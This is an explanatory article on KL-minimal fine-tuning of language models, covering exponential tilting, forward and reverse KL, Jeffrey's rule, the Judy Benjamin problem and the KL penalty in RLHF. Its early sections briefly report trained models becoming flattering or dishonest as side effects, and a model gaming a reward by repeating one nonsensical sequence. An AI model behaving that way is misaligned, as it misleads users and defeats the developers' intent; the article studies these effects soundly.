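# KL-minimal fine-tuning: changing a language model's statistics while preserving the rest of its behaviour

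## The problem of changing one thing in a language model and leaving the rest alone

It is fairly easy to change a trained language model, but much harder to change it in only one respect. KL-minimal fine-tuning addresses this difficulty. The developer states a requirement for the new model and then, among all the models that would meet it, aims for the one whose outputs differ least from the old model's, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a quantity from information theory.

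Formally, a language model is a probability distribution over texts. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) gives the standard definition. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or fragments of words), each conditional on the tokens before it, times the probability of stopping after the last token. Given a prompt, the same calculation gives a distribution over replies.

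A model's statistics are averages of text features over that distribution. A feature can be anything computed from a text, such as its length, its language or its score from a toxicity classifier. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, express a developer's wishes as target values for such averages. For example, a developer might want half of all generated biographies to be about women.

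### Why a change spreads

Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers by raising the probability of each token in an answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a scoring function gives each one a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward answers more probable. Training is on-policy when it uses outputs sampled from the current model. Off-policy training uses a fixed collection of answers, often from people or another model, and many of those may be improbable under the current model.

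None of these methods can edit the probability of one text in isolation, because no table of probabilities exists to edit. Every probability comes out of the same set of numerical weights. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, work out what follows for a single training step. If the step trains on input x_u with desired output y_u, the predictions for some other input x_o shift by approximately

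Δ log π(y | x_o) ≈ −η · A(x_o) · K(x_o, x_u) · G(x_u, y_u)

Here η is the step size, and G is the gap between the model's current prediction for x_u and the desired one. A depends only on the current probabilities for x_o. K measures how similarly the model's outputs for the two inputs depend on the weights. When K is near zero, training on x_u barely changes the prediction for x_o. Ren and Sutherland give the example of a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Training it on an image of a 4 also makes it more likely to label a 9 as a 4, because the two digits look alike. In a language model, K depends on the weights, so two prompts that look unrelated to a person don't necessarily have a small K.

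Training a language model to change one behaviour sometimes changes others too. Models trained for a warmer tone can start to flatter users and agree with them too readily, and models trained to write insecure code can turn harmful on prompts that have nothing to do with code. *Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026) starts from these two findings. Commercial models have the same problem. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, training on business skills and on resistance to adversarial agents had inadvertently contributed to dishonesty in the previous model, Opus 4.7. The company removed that training, and Opus 4.8 then did worse in a simulated retail business, where it fell for scammers more easily and negotiated worse deals.

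A developer who wants to avoid collateral change, meaning any change in behaviour that nobody asked for, needs a better safeguard than reading the training data. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) asked machine-learning researchers to predict a behaviour that each of 64 datasets would induce. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The datasets came from a deliberate search for surprising effects, so this result probably overstates how hard it is to predict the effects of ordinary training data.

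### Many models meet the same requirement

Suppose a model replies in French 10% of the time and in English otherwise, and its developer wants it to reply in French 50% of the time. Infinitely many models meet this requirement exactly. One produces the same range of French replies as before, only more often. Another uses a single French sentence for half of its replies. A third replies in French half the time but is ruder than the original in both languages.

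Training that rewards only the stated requirement does nothing to preserve the rest of the model's behaviour. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) describes the extreme case, in which a model trained by plain reinforcement learning to avoid toxic text can degenerate into producing one nonsensical sequence over and over, earning a perfect reward because the sequence isn't toxic.

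The developer therefore needs a second rule to choose among the models that meet the requirement. Of all the distributions with the desired averages, Khalifa and colleagues pick the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original model. They do this partly because open-ended writing has no correct answers to compare against, so the original model is the best available standard of fluency. The drawback is that this rule also tends to preserve any faults in the original model that the requirement doesn't address.

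### KL divergence

For two distributions p and q over the same outcomes, the KL divergence is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) · log [p(x) / q(x)]

The KL divergence KL(p‖q) is the average, over samples drawn from p, of the logarithm of the ratio of each sample's probability under p to its probability under q. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are identical.

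In the French example, write π0 for the old model and π for the new one, and look only at the choice of language. The old probabilities are 0.9 for English and 0.1 for French, and the new ones are 0.5 and 0.5. Then

D(π‖π0) = 0.5 · log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats

With the two models swapped, the result is different:

D(π0‖π) = 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats

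Reversing the KL divergence flips the sign of each logarithm. It also changes the weights, because the average is now over the old model's outputs instead of the new model's. This makes a large difference when fine-tuning removes a behaviour or adds a new one.

| Change from the old model to the new one | D(π‖π0) | D(π0‖π) |
|---|---|---|
| French rises from 10% to 50% | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| French falls from 10% to one in a million | 0.11 | 1.06 |
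| German rises from one in a million to 1% | 0.08 | 0.01 |

D(π‖π0) penalises the loss of old behaviour only lightly. If the new model drops a behaviour that made up a share s of the old model's outputs and leaves the proportions of everything else unchanged, the divergence is −log(1 − s). A new model could therefore lose half of the old model's behaviour with a divergence of only 0.69 nats. This direction heavily penalises outputs that the old model would hardly ever have produced. D(π0‖π) penalises new outputs lightly, but it grows without limit as the new model's probability for something the old one did approaches zero. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes the two directions in much the same way for reinforcement learning. It uses the customary labels "mode-seeking" for D(π‖π0), because a model can keep it low by concentrating on part of what the reference does, and "mode-covering"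 for D(π0‖π).

D(π‖π0), with the model in training first, is usually called reverse KL, and D(π0‖π), with the fixed distribution first, is usually called forward KL. These names are used inconsistently, so only the order of the arguments reliably identifies the direction. For example, Khalifa and colleagues call the divergence of their target distribution from the original model "forward" in one place and the divergence of their trained model from the original "reverse" in another, though the original is the second argument both times.

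There are far too many possible texts to list, but the KL divergence between two language models can be calculated token by token. Each model's probability for a text is the product of its next-token probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities is a sum with one term per token. The KL divergence over whole texts is therefore the sum of the divergences between the models' next-token distributions, averaged over texts sampled from the first model.

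Suppose the first word of a reply is "Hello" or "Bonjour", with the probabilities above. After "Hello" the two models continue identically. After "Bonjour" the old model is formal half of the time and the new one 80% of the time, which adds a divergence of 0.19 nats at the second step. The new model begins half of its replies with "Bonjour", so the total divergence is 0.51 + 0.5 · 0.19, or about 0.61 nats. The change the developer asked for accounts for 0.51 nats. The other 0.10 comes from the change in formality, which the developer didn't ask for and a KL-minimal solution would not make.

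A small KL divergence per token adds up over a long text. At 0.01 nats per token, a 500-token reply has a divergence of 5 nats, so a typical reply sampled from the new model is about 150 times as probable under that model as under the old one. Readers therefore need to know whether a published KL value is per token or per text to interpret it.

Nobody can compute the whole-text value exactly for real models, because the sum runs over infinitely many strings. Practitioners estimate it by sampling texts from the first model and averaging the log-ratios, usually over a collection of prompts as well. Amini and colleagues point out that an estimate from few samples is noisy and can even be negative. They reduce the noise by computing the exact divergence between the next-token distributions at each position in the sampled texts.

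### Four things a developer might want to preserve

"Leave everything else as it was" can mean at least four things, and KL divergence bears on them very unequally.

In the narrowest sense, a model's behaviour is its distribution of outputs on the training prompts. A KL term measures how far this distribution has changed, so minimising it limits the change directly. As described above, though, it penalises lost behaviours only lightly.

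A KL term computed on the training prompts doesn't directly constrain outputs on other prompts. If a company fine-tunes a model on customer-service questions and computes the KL term on those questions, the term doesn't measure changes in how the model writes poems. It may still limit those changes indirectly, because a model whose outputs changed little on the training prompts may also have changed little in its weights, and so in its outputs elsewhere. But this, too, depends on K. Training in one setting can change behaviour in another. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that a reward applied under one optional personality also raised mentions of goblins in conversations without it.

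A developer may care more about a model's abilities, as measured by benchmarks, than about its exact outputs. KL divergence tracks these abilities only loosely. If the new model opens every answer with a greeting that the old one almost never used, the divergence is large, but the new model's arithmetic may be as good as ever. The divergence can also be small when ability declines. If the error rate on single-word answers rises from 1% to 5% and nothing else changes, the divergence per answer is only about 0.04 nats.

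Benchmarks can also miss changes that matter. Hahm and colleagues trained models on documents about invented characters, each with two traits. One character explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. After this training, the models' answers showed neither trait at more than a negligible rate, and one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, had largely unchanged scores on two standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the rubber-duck style alone, and the models began urging users to let their friendships go. Across three such characters and two models, the trait left out of the second round of training appeared in 23% to 93% of answers. The same fine-tuning did not produce that trait in models that had not been trained on the documents. The first round had therefore changed how the models responded to later training,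 which could not be seen in the benchmark scores or in the models' answers before the second round.

Finally, someone who studies or monitors a model through its internal representations, the vectors it computes on the way to an output, may want those to stay the same. KL divergence compares only outputs. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that two models can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence even when no linear transformation maps the internal vectors of one onto those of the other. They constructed such pairs deliberately for the proof, whereas a fine-tuned model starts from the old model's weights, so its representations may well stay more similar. But a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee this.

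### Which model counts as the original

Developers usually fine-tune a model more than once. A pretrained model has learned to continue text from a large corpus. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on examples of instructions and good answers turns it into an instruction-tuned model, and further training on human preferences or other rewards usually follows.

At any of these stages, the base model is the model before that stage's fine-tuning. The reference model is the fixed model used to compute the KL penalty, which is subtracted from the reward and grows as the fine-tuned model diverges from the reference. Khalifa and colleagues use GPT-2, a pretrained model with no instruction tuning, as both. In preference training, the reference model is "typically the result of SFT" (Ren and Sutherland).

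The choice of reference model determines which behaviour a small divergence preserves. A model that stays close to an instruction-tuned reference keeps that reference's habits, along with any damage SFT did to the pretrained model. If each training stage uses the previous stage's output as its reference, the model can stay close to the reference at every stage and still end up far from the original model.

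Mathematical results can establish which distribution is KL-minimal and what its KL value implies, but they mostly concern an ideal solution that training only approximates. Researchers can test the effect of a KL term by training the same model with and without it, though they usually use smaller models and take few measurements. Published training recipes and reports on deployed models show what developers do at full scale and which side effects reached users, but they seldom include the comparison run needed to isolate the KL term's effect.

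## The closest distribution that meets a target

When Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia biographies, only 7.4% of the biographies the model then generated were about women. Suppose a developer wants that share to be 50%. The KL-minimal solution is the distribution p that meets the target with the smallest D(p‖π0). For a target like this, a few lines of calculus give p exactly.

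### Deriving the solution

Let φ(x) be the feature, here 1 if text x is a biography of a woman and 0 if it isn't, and let μ be the target for its average. The task is to choose the probabilities p(x) that minimise

Σ p(x) · log [p(x) / π0(x)]

while keeping Σ p(x)φ(x) = μ and Σ p(x) = 1.

The standard tool for minimising under constraints is the method of Lagrange multipliers. It attaches a number to each constraint, λ for the target and ν for the total, and combines everything into a single expression:

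Σ p(x) · log [p(x) / π0(x)] − λ · (Σ p(x)φ(x) − μ) − ν · (Σ p(x) − 1)

At the minimum, the derivative of this expression with respect to each p(x) is zero:

log [p(x) / π0(x)] + 1 − λφ(x) − ν = 0

Solving for p(x) gives

p(x) = π0(x) · exp(λφ(x)) / Z, with Z = Σ π0(x) · exp(λφ(x))

The constant Z absorbs ν and makes the probabilities add up to one. KL divergence is convex in p, so the point where the derivatives are zero is the minimum.

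Statisticians call this operation exponential tilting. It multiplies each text's old probability by a factor that depends only on the feature. With several requirements, λφ(x) becomes the sum λ1φ1(x) + λ2φ2(x) + …, with one weight per feature.

Only one value of λ can hit the target, because raising λ raises the average of φ, at a rate equal to the variance of φ under the tilted distribution. In *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025) find the weights for many features at once by maximising λ·μ − log Z, estimating Z from samples of the original model. They also prove that suitable weights exist whenever the targets lie strictly inside the range of averages that some distribution could achieve.

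The formula for p gives the relative probability of any two finished texts, but not the next-token probabilities that a language model uses to write a biography. Developers therefore train a model to approximate p, though it may be unable to match p exactly.

### What the tilt preserves and what it moves

In the biography example, λ follows directly from the odds. The old odds of a woman's biography are 0.074 to 0.926, and the target odds are even. The tilt must therefore multiply the odds by 0.926/0.074, or about 12.5, which makes λ = log 12.5 ≈ 2.53. Then Z = 0.926 + 0.074 · 12.5 ≈ 1.85. Each biography of a woman becomes 12.5/1.85 ≈ 6.76 times as likely as before, and each of the others becomes 1/1.85 ≈ 0.54 times as likely. The divergence is

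D(p‖π0) = 0.5 · log 6.76 + 0.5 · log 0.54 ≈ 0.65 nats

Because all the women's biographies share one multiplier, their probabilities relative to each other stay the same. If the old model writes about women novelists three times as often as women chemists, the new one does too. The same is true of the men's biographies (for simplicity, we treat all the others as men's). The tilt changes only how often the model writes each of the two kinds of biography.

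This is Jeffrey's rule, after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who wanted a way to revise beliefs on uncertain evidence. Someone who sees a piece of cloth in dim light might come away 70% sure that it is blue. Jeffrey's rule moves the probability of "blue" to 0.7 and leaves all probabilities conditional on the colour alone. In general, if the new probabilities of the groups A1, A2, ... are q1, q2, ..., the new probability of any event B is

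p(B) = q1 · π0(B | A1) + q2 · π0(B | A2) + ...

Minimising KL divergence leads to the same rule because the divergence is the sum of two parts. The first is the divergence between the old and new group shares, which the target fixes. The second is the average divergence within groups, weighted by their new shares, which is zero when the relative probabilities within each group stay the same. *Updating Probabilities* (2014) points out that ordinary conditioning, where one group gets probability 1, is a special case of Jeffrey's rule, which is a special case of KL minimisation.

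The tilt can still change the overall frequency of other features. Suppose that 20% of the men's biographies and 10% of the women's are about sport. The old model then writes about sport in 0.926 · 20% + 0.074 · 10% ≈ 19.3% of all biographies, close to the 19.5% that Khalifa and colleagues measured. After the tilt raises the share of women from 7.4% to 50%, the share about sport falls to 0.5 · 20% + 0.5 · 10% = 15%.

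The same thing happens to any feature that correlates with the one the developer targets. The average of a feature ψ changes by exactly the covariance, under the old model, between ψ and the multiplier exp(λφ)/Z. Features independent of φ keep their averages. A tilt that favours a group also makes stereotypes about that group more common. For example, if the old model's biographies of women discuss marriage more than its biographies of men do, a tilt towards biographies of women will make marriage a more common topic overall.

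The developer could also require that sport stay at 19.3%. The solution then has a weight for sport as well, and the model writes about sport more often within both groups.

| | Old model | Half women | Half women, sport held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of biographies about women | 7.4% | 50% | 50% |
| Sport among men's biographies | 20% | 20% | 25.4% |
| Sport among women's biographies | 10% | 10% | 13.1% |
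| Sport overall | 19.3% | 15% | 19.3% |
| D(p‖π0) in nats | 0 | 0.647 | 0.654 |

"Leave everything else as it was" is therefore ambiguous even in this tiny example. With half of the biographies about women, no distribution keeps both the old rates within the groups and the old overall rate. Minimising KL divergence keeps the rates within the groups unless the developer specifies otherwise. Keeping the overall rate instead takes only 0.007 nats here, but the developer has to know that the overall rate of sport may change.

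### When every output must comply

A target of 50% is a distributional constraint, since it fixes an average and no single text can violate it. A pointwise constraint applies to every text, for example that all biographies must be about women. The average of φ must then be 1, its highest possible value, and no finite λ achieves this. As λ grows, the probability of each man's biography shrinks towards zero. In the limit, the solution is the old model conditioned on the requirement:

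p(x) = π0(x) / π0(A) if x is in A, and 0 otherwise

where A is the set of texts that comply. The divergence is −log π0(A), which for all-women biographies is −log 0.074 ≈ 2.6 nats.

Rejection sampling draws exact samples from the KL-minimal distribution without any training. The developer generates texts from the old model and throws away those that fail the requirement. The method also works for the 50% target if the developer keeps every woman's biography and a random 8% of the men's, because 8% is the ratio of the two multipliers, 0.54 to 6.76.

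The drawback of rejection sampling is that it discards most of the texts it generates. Getting one woman's biography takes 13.5 attempts on average. Khalifa and colleagues also required texts to contain particular words. One of these, "amusing", appeared in about 6 of every 100,000 texts from the original model, so rejection sampling would need almost 17,000 attempts per usable text. Training aims to do this work once instead of repeating it for every text.

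### The Pythagorean identity

Let c be any distribution that meets the target exactly, and let p be the KL-minimal solution. Then

D(c‖π0) = D(c‖p) + D(p‖π0)

This has the form of Pythagoras's theorem, with KL divergences in place of squared lengths. The divergence of any compliant distribution from the old model equals the unavoidable amount, D(p‖π0), plus the divergence of that distribution from the KL-minimal solution p.

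The proof starts from the identity log(c/π0) = log(c/p) + log(p/π0), which holds for any text x. Averaging the first term on the right over samples from c gives D(c‖p). By the tilting formula, the second term is λφ(x) − log Z, whose average under c is λμ − log Z. This average is the same for every distribution that meets the target, including p, and for p it equals D(p‖π0).

The solution is therefore unique. D(c‖p) is positive unless c and p are identical, so every other compliant distribution has a strictly larger divergence from the old model. In the table above, the distribution that also holds sport steady still meets the 50% target, so its divergence of 0.654 nats is the sum of the minimum, 0.647, and its divergence from the simpler solution, 0.007.

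The identity also shows that if a fine-tuned model hits its target exactly, D(c‖p) measures all the change that the target did not require. If the target is "at least 50%" and the old model falls short of it, the left side of the identity can exceed the right, but the solution is still unique.

Khalifa and colleagues apply the identity three times to prove that targets can be added in stages. A developer can impose one target, find the solution, and later project that solution onto a longer list of targets. The result is the same as imposing the whole list on the original model from the start. The longer list has to include the old target, because adjusting sport on its own would usually disturb the share of women.

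### Where the rule comes from

Gaifman and Vasudevan (2012), in *Deceptive updating and minimal information methods*, trace the idea to Maxwell and Boltzmann's work on gases. In 1957 the physicist E. T. Jaynes turned it into a general rule, the principle of maximum entropy: choose the most spread-out distribution that fits what you know. This is the same as minimising KL divergence from a uniform distribution. Jaynes's version would be useless for language, because a uniform distribution over strings of tokens produces almost entirely gibberish. KL divergence, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced in 1951, made it possible to start from any distribution, and Kullback developed the minimisation problem in a 1959 book. Imre Csiszár worked out its geometry in 1975, and *Updating Probabilities* credits the exponential form of the solution to his theorems.

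Smith and colleagues justify using KL divergence as the distance by noting that it is tractable for several kinds of generative model. In 1980, John Shore and Rodney Johnson argued for it from axioms that any rule for turning an old distribution and some target averages into a new distribution should satisfy. The rule should give a single answer that doesn't depend on how one labels the outcomes. Information about one group of outcomes shouldn't change the probabilities within another. Separate information about two independent systems should give the same result whether one handles the systems separately or together. Shore and Johnson showed that, among rules that minimise some function of the two distributions, only those equivalent to minimising D(p‖π0) satisfy all the axioms.

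The axiom about independent systems is the main one that distinguishes KL divergence from its rivals. Suppose a model replies in French 10% of the time and is formal half of the time in either language, and the developer wants 50% French and 60% formal. The KL-minimal solution multiplies the original probabilities by one factor that depends on language and another that depends on tone, so the two remain independent and 60% of replies are formal in each language. If the developer instead minimises the squared change, Σ (p − π0)²/π0, the multiplier is a sum of a language term and a tone term, and 52% of French replies and 68% of English ones are formal. Tone now depends on language, which it didn't in the old model and which the targets don't require.

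Critics doubt that every rational person must accept the axioms. Grove and Halpern (2013), in *Probability Update*, call such criteria plausible but "certainly not compelling". They cite the philosopher Jos Uffink, who argued in 1995 that a weaker and more defensible notion of consistency allows a family of rules. This is a serious problem for anyone who claims that the KL answer follows from logic alone. It matters less for a developer, who can adopt the axioms simply because they describe a kind of restraint that is useful in fine-tuning.

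### The Judy Benjamin problem

The best-known objection to the rule is an example from *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics* (van Fraassen, 1981). Judy Benjamin, the heroine of the film *Private Benjamin*, is lost during war games. The terrain is divided into Blue (friendly) and Red (enemy) territory, each with a Headquarters area and a Second Company area. Judy gives each of the four areas a probability of 1/4. Her headquarters then radios that it doesn't know whether she is in Red territory, but that if she is, the probability is 3/4 that she is in the Red Headquarters area. What probability should she now give to being in Blue territory?

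Most people say 1/2, as before, since the message concerned only Red territory. Minimising D(p‖π0) gives about 0.533.

Red becomes less likely because of how KL divergence splits into parts. Moving the odds within Red from even to 3:1 produces a divergence of 0.13 nats within Red. The total KL divergence includes this amount multiplied by the *new* probability of Red, so making Red less likely reduces this term. Moving the split between Red and Blue adds a second term, but it is tiny for small moves. The total is smallest when the odds of Red are multiplied by exp(−0.13) ≈ 0.88, which lowers the probability of Red to 0.467.

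Van Fraassen compared the result to "wishful thinking", since Judy grows more confident that she is safe as the news about Red gets worse. Any odds other than 1:1 make Blue more likely, even odds that favour the Second Company area. Gaifman and Vasudevan call an updating method deceptive when news can lower the probability of some event but never raise it. They imagine someone who knows that the relevant number is written on a piece of paper but hasn't looked at it yet. This person knows that looking will either lower the probability of Red or leave it unchanged. If the probability might fall, it should already be lower. Gaifman and Vasudevan turn this into a pair of bets that the person would accept, even though the pair might lose money and can never make any.

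They prove that KL minimisation is deceptive for every requirement on a conditional probability, provided that the starting distribution gives every outcome a nonzero probability. For requirements on a simple average, whether it is deceptive depends on the feature. It is not deceptive for a plain share, such as the share of women's biographies, because under Jeffrey's rule any other probability changes linearly with the target. If a higher target lowers that probability, a lower target raises it.

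### Replies to the problem

Peter Williams defended the KL answer in correspondence that van Fraassen reports in a footnote. As the message gets more extreme, Judy approaches certainty that she is not in the Red Second Company area. Once she is certain, three equally likely areas remain, two of them Blue, so ordinary conditioning makes the probability of Blue 2/3. The KL answer approaches 2/3 smoothly. A rule that gives 1/2 for every less extreme message must either jump to 2/3 when she becomes certain or contradict conditioning. Van Fraassen thought this argument might begin to justify the KL rule.

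Grove and Halpern defend the answer 1/2 by modelling the message as a true report of what headquarters believes. They give Judy a uniform distribution over the beliefs that headquarters might hold, and condition on the report. The probability of Blue then stays at 1/2 whatever the reported odds. They acknowledge how much this depends on their assumptions, including which quantities are taken to be uniform. McCutcheon, in *Regression to the Mean and Judy Benjamin*, finds the uniform assumption unrealistic because it implies that headquarters is very unlikely to have nearly ruled out Blue.

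McCutcheon also argues more directly against always answering 1/2. Headquarters could rule out the Red Second Company area by saying either "if you are in Red, you are certainly not in Second Company" or "if you are not in the Red Headquarters area, you are certainly not in Red Second Company". The reasoning that leaves Blue at 1/2 after the first message should also leave the Red Headquarters area at 1/4 after the second, which puts Blue at 3/4. Yet both messages rule out the same area. McCutcheon concludes that in this extreme case the answer should lie between 1/2 and 2/3.

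In *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*, Douven and Romeijn (2009) argue that whether learning a conditional should change the probability of its condition depends on context. If Sarah learns that a wedding party will occupy the indoor area of a hotel, so that rain would rule out drinks there, she has no reason to think rain less likely. But suppose Kate hears that if Henry robbed the jeweller, he must also have shot him. If she doubts that Henry could shoot anyone, she should become less confident that he is the robber. In cases like Sarah's and Judy's, Douven and Romeijn treat the unchanged probability of the condition as part of the input and apply Jeffrey's rule.

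They also show that minimising the divergence in the other direction, D(π0‖p), gives the same result. The divergence due to the change within Red is then weighted by Red's *old* probability, so shrinking Red doesn't reduce it. In *Learning from Conditionals*, Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2019) go further and argue that widely accepted Bayesian norms single out one way of learning a conditional, which also uses this reversed divergence.

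Much of this dispute concerns what Judy is justified in believing. A developer has no true share of women's biographies to estimate and no bets to place on the next target, but the same arithmetic applies. Suppose a developer requires every woman's biography to name her birthplace, and only 10% of them currently do. The KL-minimal solution removes the other 90% and scales up the probability of all the remaining biographies. The share of biographies about women falls from 7.4% to 0.8%, and the KL divergence from the original model is 0.07 nats. Keeping the share at 7.4% would raise the divergence to 0.17 nats, so the KL-minimal solution preserves that share only if the developer adds it as a second target.

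Reversing the divergence does not help with a strict ban, because D(π0‖p) is infinite for any p that satisfies it. For a simple target share, such as 50% women, both directions give the same solution, because each divergence is smallest when the distribution within each group stays the same.

Chat models avoid part of the problem because users choose the prompts, so a requirement on answers to medical questions can't make those questions rarer. But it can still change what the model mentions in its replies. If every mention of a drug must come with a warning, and the original model seldom gives one, the closest compliant model will mention drugs less often.

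## How the KL penalty in alignment fine-tuning relates to the constrained problem

Most developers who fine-tune a model against a reward never state a target like "50% women". In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developer trains the language model to maximise

J(π) = E_π[r(x)] − β · D(π‖π0)

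The first term is the average reward of the model's outputs. The second is the KL penalty, whose weight β the developer chooses, and π0 is the reference model. The solution has the same form as the solution to the problem of hitting a target with the smallest possible divergence.

### The optimum of the penalised objective

Take the old model and tilt it by the reward:

p_β(x) = π0(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

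The divergence of any model π from this tilted distribution is

D(π‖p_β) = E_π[log π(x) − log π0(x) − r(x)/β + log Z] = D(π‖π0) − E_π[r(x)]/β + log Z

Multiplying by −β and rearranging gives

J(π) = β · log Z − β · D(π‖p_β)

Because Z doesn't depend on π, raising J is the same as lowering D(π‖p_β). J is highest at π = p_β, where the divergence is zero. This is Theorem 1 of Korbak and colleagues, which also covers models that can't reproduce p_β exactly. Among the distributions a network can represent, the one with the highest J has the smallest D(π‖p_β).

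The penalty measures the fine-tuned model's divergence from the old model, but training as a whole minimises its divergence from the tilted one.

In the biography example, let the reward be 1 for a biography of a woman and 0 for any other, and let β be 0.396. In the old model, 7.4% of biographies are about women, so J = 0.074. In the tilted model, 50% are, and J = 0.5 − 0.396 · 0.647 ≈ 0.244. A model that writes only about women gets the full reward of 1, but its divergence from the old model is at least 2.6 nats, so its J is at most −0.03, which is lower than the old model's.

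Emanuel Todorov and others developed the penalty in control theory in the 2000s, under the name KL-control. In 2017 Natasha Jaques and colleagues applied it to sequence generators in *Sequence Tutor* and called the approach "conservative fine-tuning". They later applied it to dialogue. In 2019 Daniel Ziegler and colleagues combined it with a reward model trained on human comparisons, and later RLHF work adopted this combination. Korbak and colleagues, who gave the proof above in 2022, say that Ziegler's paper mentions the tilted optimum only briefly and doesn't derive it.

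### A price instead of a target

The solution to the constrained problem multiplies each text's probability by exp(λφ(x)), and the solution to the penalised problem multiplies it by exp(r(x)/β). When the reward is the feature, these are the same family of distributions, with λ = 1/β. The developer chooses the feature's average in the constrained problem, which determines λ, but chooses β in the penalised problem and accepts the resulting average.

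| β | Share of biographies about women | D(π‖π0) in nats |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.4% | 0 |
| 1 | 18% | 0.06 |
| 0.396 | 50% | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 2.60 |

β is a price, in units of reward per nat. At the 50% solution, one more percentage point of women adds about 0.025 nats. At a price of 0.396 per nat, this costs 0.01, exactly the reward it would bring in, so training has no reason to go further.

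The trouble with fixing a price is that the resulting average depends on the starting model. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works this out for rewards of 0 and 1. If the old model earns the reward at rate A and the developer wants rate μ, then

1/β = log [μ/(1 − μ)] + log [(1 − A)/A]

To reach a 90% success rate, β has to be 0.23 if the old model succeeds 10% of the time and 0.455 if it succeeds half the time. If the old model already succeeds 90% of the time, no finite β is right, because any reward pushes it past the target. Comparing two models trained at the same β therefore mixes up the strength of the penalty with each model's initial success rate. Dymetman suggests estimating A from a batch of the old model's outputs and setting β from the desired μ.

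A single β multiplies the odds of a woman by the same factor for every prompt. At β = 0.396, if the old model makes 80% of its nurses and 3% of its engineers women, the new shares are 98% and 28%. A single target for the average across prompts would also give every prompt the same multiplier. To make half of the nurses and half of the engineers women, the developer has to set a separate target for each occupation.

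With several features, the constrained problem has a separate weight for each, while the penalised problem has a single β for a reward that already combines them. Changing β scales all the weights together, so it can't raise the proportion of women without also increasing whatever else is rewarded.

A KL penalty with a fixed weight is still the sensible choice for many rewards. Nobody knows what average score from a preference model would be right, so a target of exactly 3.7 would be meaningless, and it is reasonable to raise the score only as far as the gain justifies the change to the model. For a plain statistic like the share of women, though, the developer cares about reaching a specific target.

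When every output must comply, no value of β makes the conditioned model the unique optimum. The penalised optimum approaches that model as β shrinks towards zero, but Dymetman points out that at β = 0 every compliant model scores equally well on the objective.

### Why a reward for each text cannot mean "half of them"

Without a penalty, no choice of rewards makes 50% women the best outcome. If a biography of a woman earns a and any other earns b, a model with a share s of women has average reward

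s · a + (1 − s) · b

This is a straight line in s, so it can't peak between 0 and 1. It is highest at s = 1 if a is larger, highest at s = 0 if b is larger, and flat if they are equal. Korbak and colleagues raise this as a general objection to reward maximisation, arguing that a reward that scores one text at a time cannot define a preference about proportions.

The KL penalty adds the missing curvature, which allows β = 0.396 to produce 50%. But the objective doesn't include 50% as a target. If the original model had written about women 30% of the time, the same reward and β would have produced 84%.

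One way around this is to make the reward depend on the model's current behaviour. *MaD-RL* (2026) counts how often each kind of output occurs among the model's samples and computes rewards from the gap between those frequencies and a target. In one version, which minimises the KL divergence of the target frequencies from the model's, the reward for a kind of output is its target frequency divided by its current frequency, minus 1. With a target of half women and a current share of 7.4%, each biography of a woman would get a reward of 5.76 and each of the others −0.46. Both rewards shrink to zero as the model reaches 50%. This sets the statistic directly, but the formula doesn't include π0, so it doesn't by itself preserve everything else within each group.

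### The Bayesian reading

The formula for p_β looks like Bayes's theorem, in which the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood of the evidence. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, argues for interpreting the formula this way. The old model is the prior, exp(r(x)/β) is the evidence from the reward, and the tilted distribution is the posterior. Training is then variational inference, which approximates a posterior that is too complicated to compute by finding the closest distribution in a simpler family.

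This reading separates the question of which distribution the developer wants from the question of how to get a model that produces it. Describing fine-tuning as reward maximisation conflates the two. Under this reading, training and rejection sampling are two ways of approximating the same posterior. If a fine-tuned model is disappointing, the developer can ask whether the target was wrong or whether training failed to approximate it well.

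Korbak also uses it to explain why RLHF works. He credits the KL minimisation, because reinforcement learning degenerates without a KL term and Khalifa and colleagues' method works well with KL minimisation alone. The claim about degeneration has since weakened. Dymetman cites recent work on reasoning models that recommends dropping the penalty altogether as needlessly conservative, at least for long chains of reasoning with checkable answers.

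The analogy is also limited because real evidence has a definite weight, but here the weight depends on β, and the reward data don't determine which β is correct. Halving β squares exp(r(x)/β), which is equivalent to counting the same evidence twice.

Whether a developer should want a posterior at all is also debatable. Korbak thinks a language model shouldn't produce only one text, even if that text were the best. This is convincing for stories, but less so for someone asking about the safe dose of a drug, who wants the best answer every time. A developer who values variety could also reward it directly. Korbak grants that there is a case for a single best output in tasks like translation, but replies that a full distribution lets people measure the model's uncertainty and often leads to better outputs than picking the most probable one.

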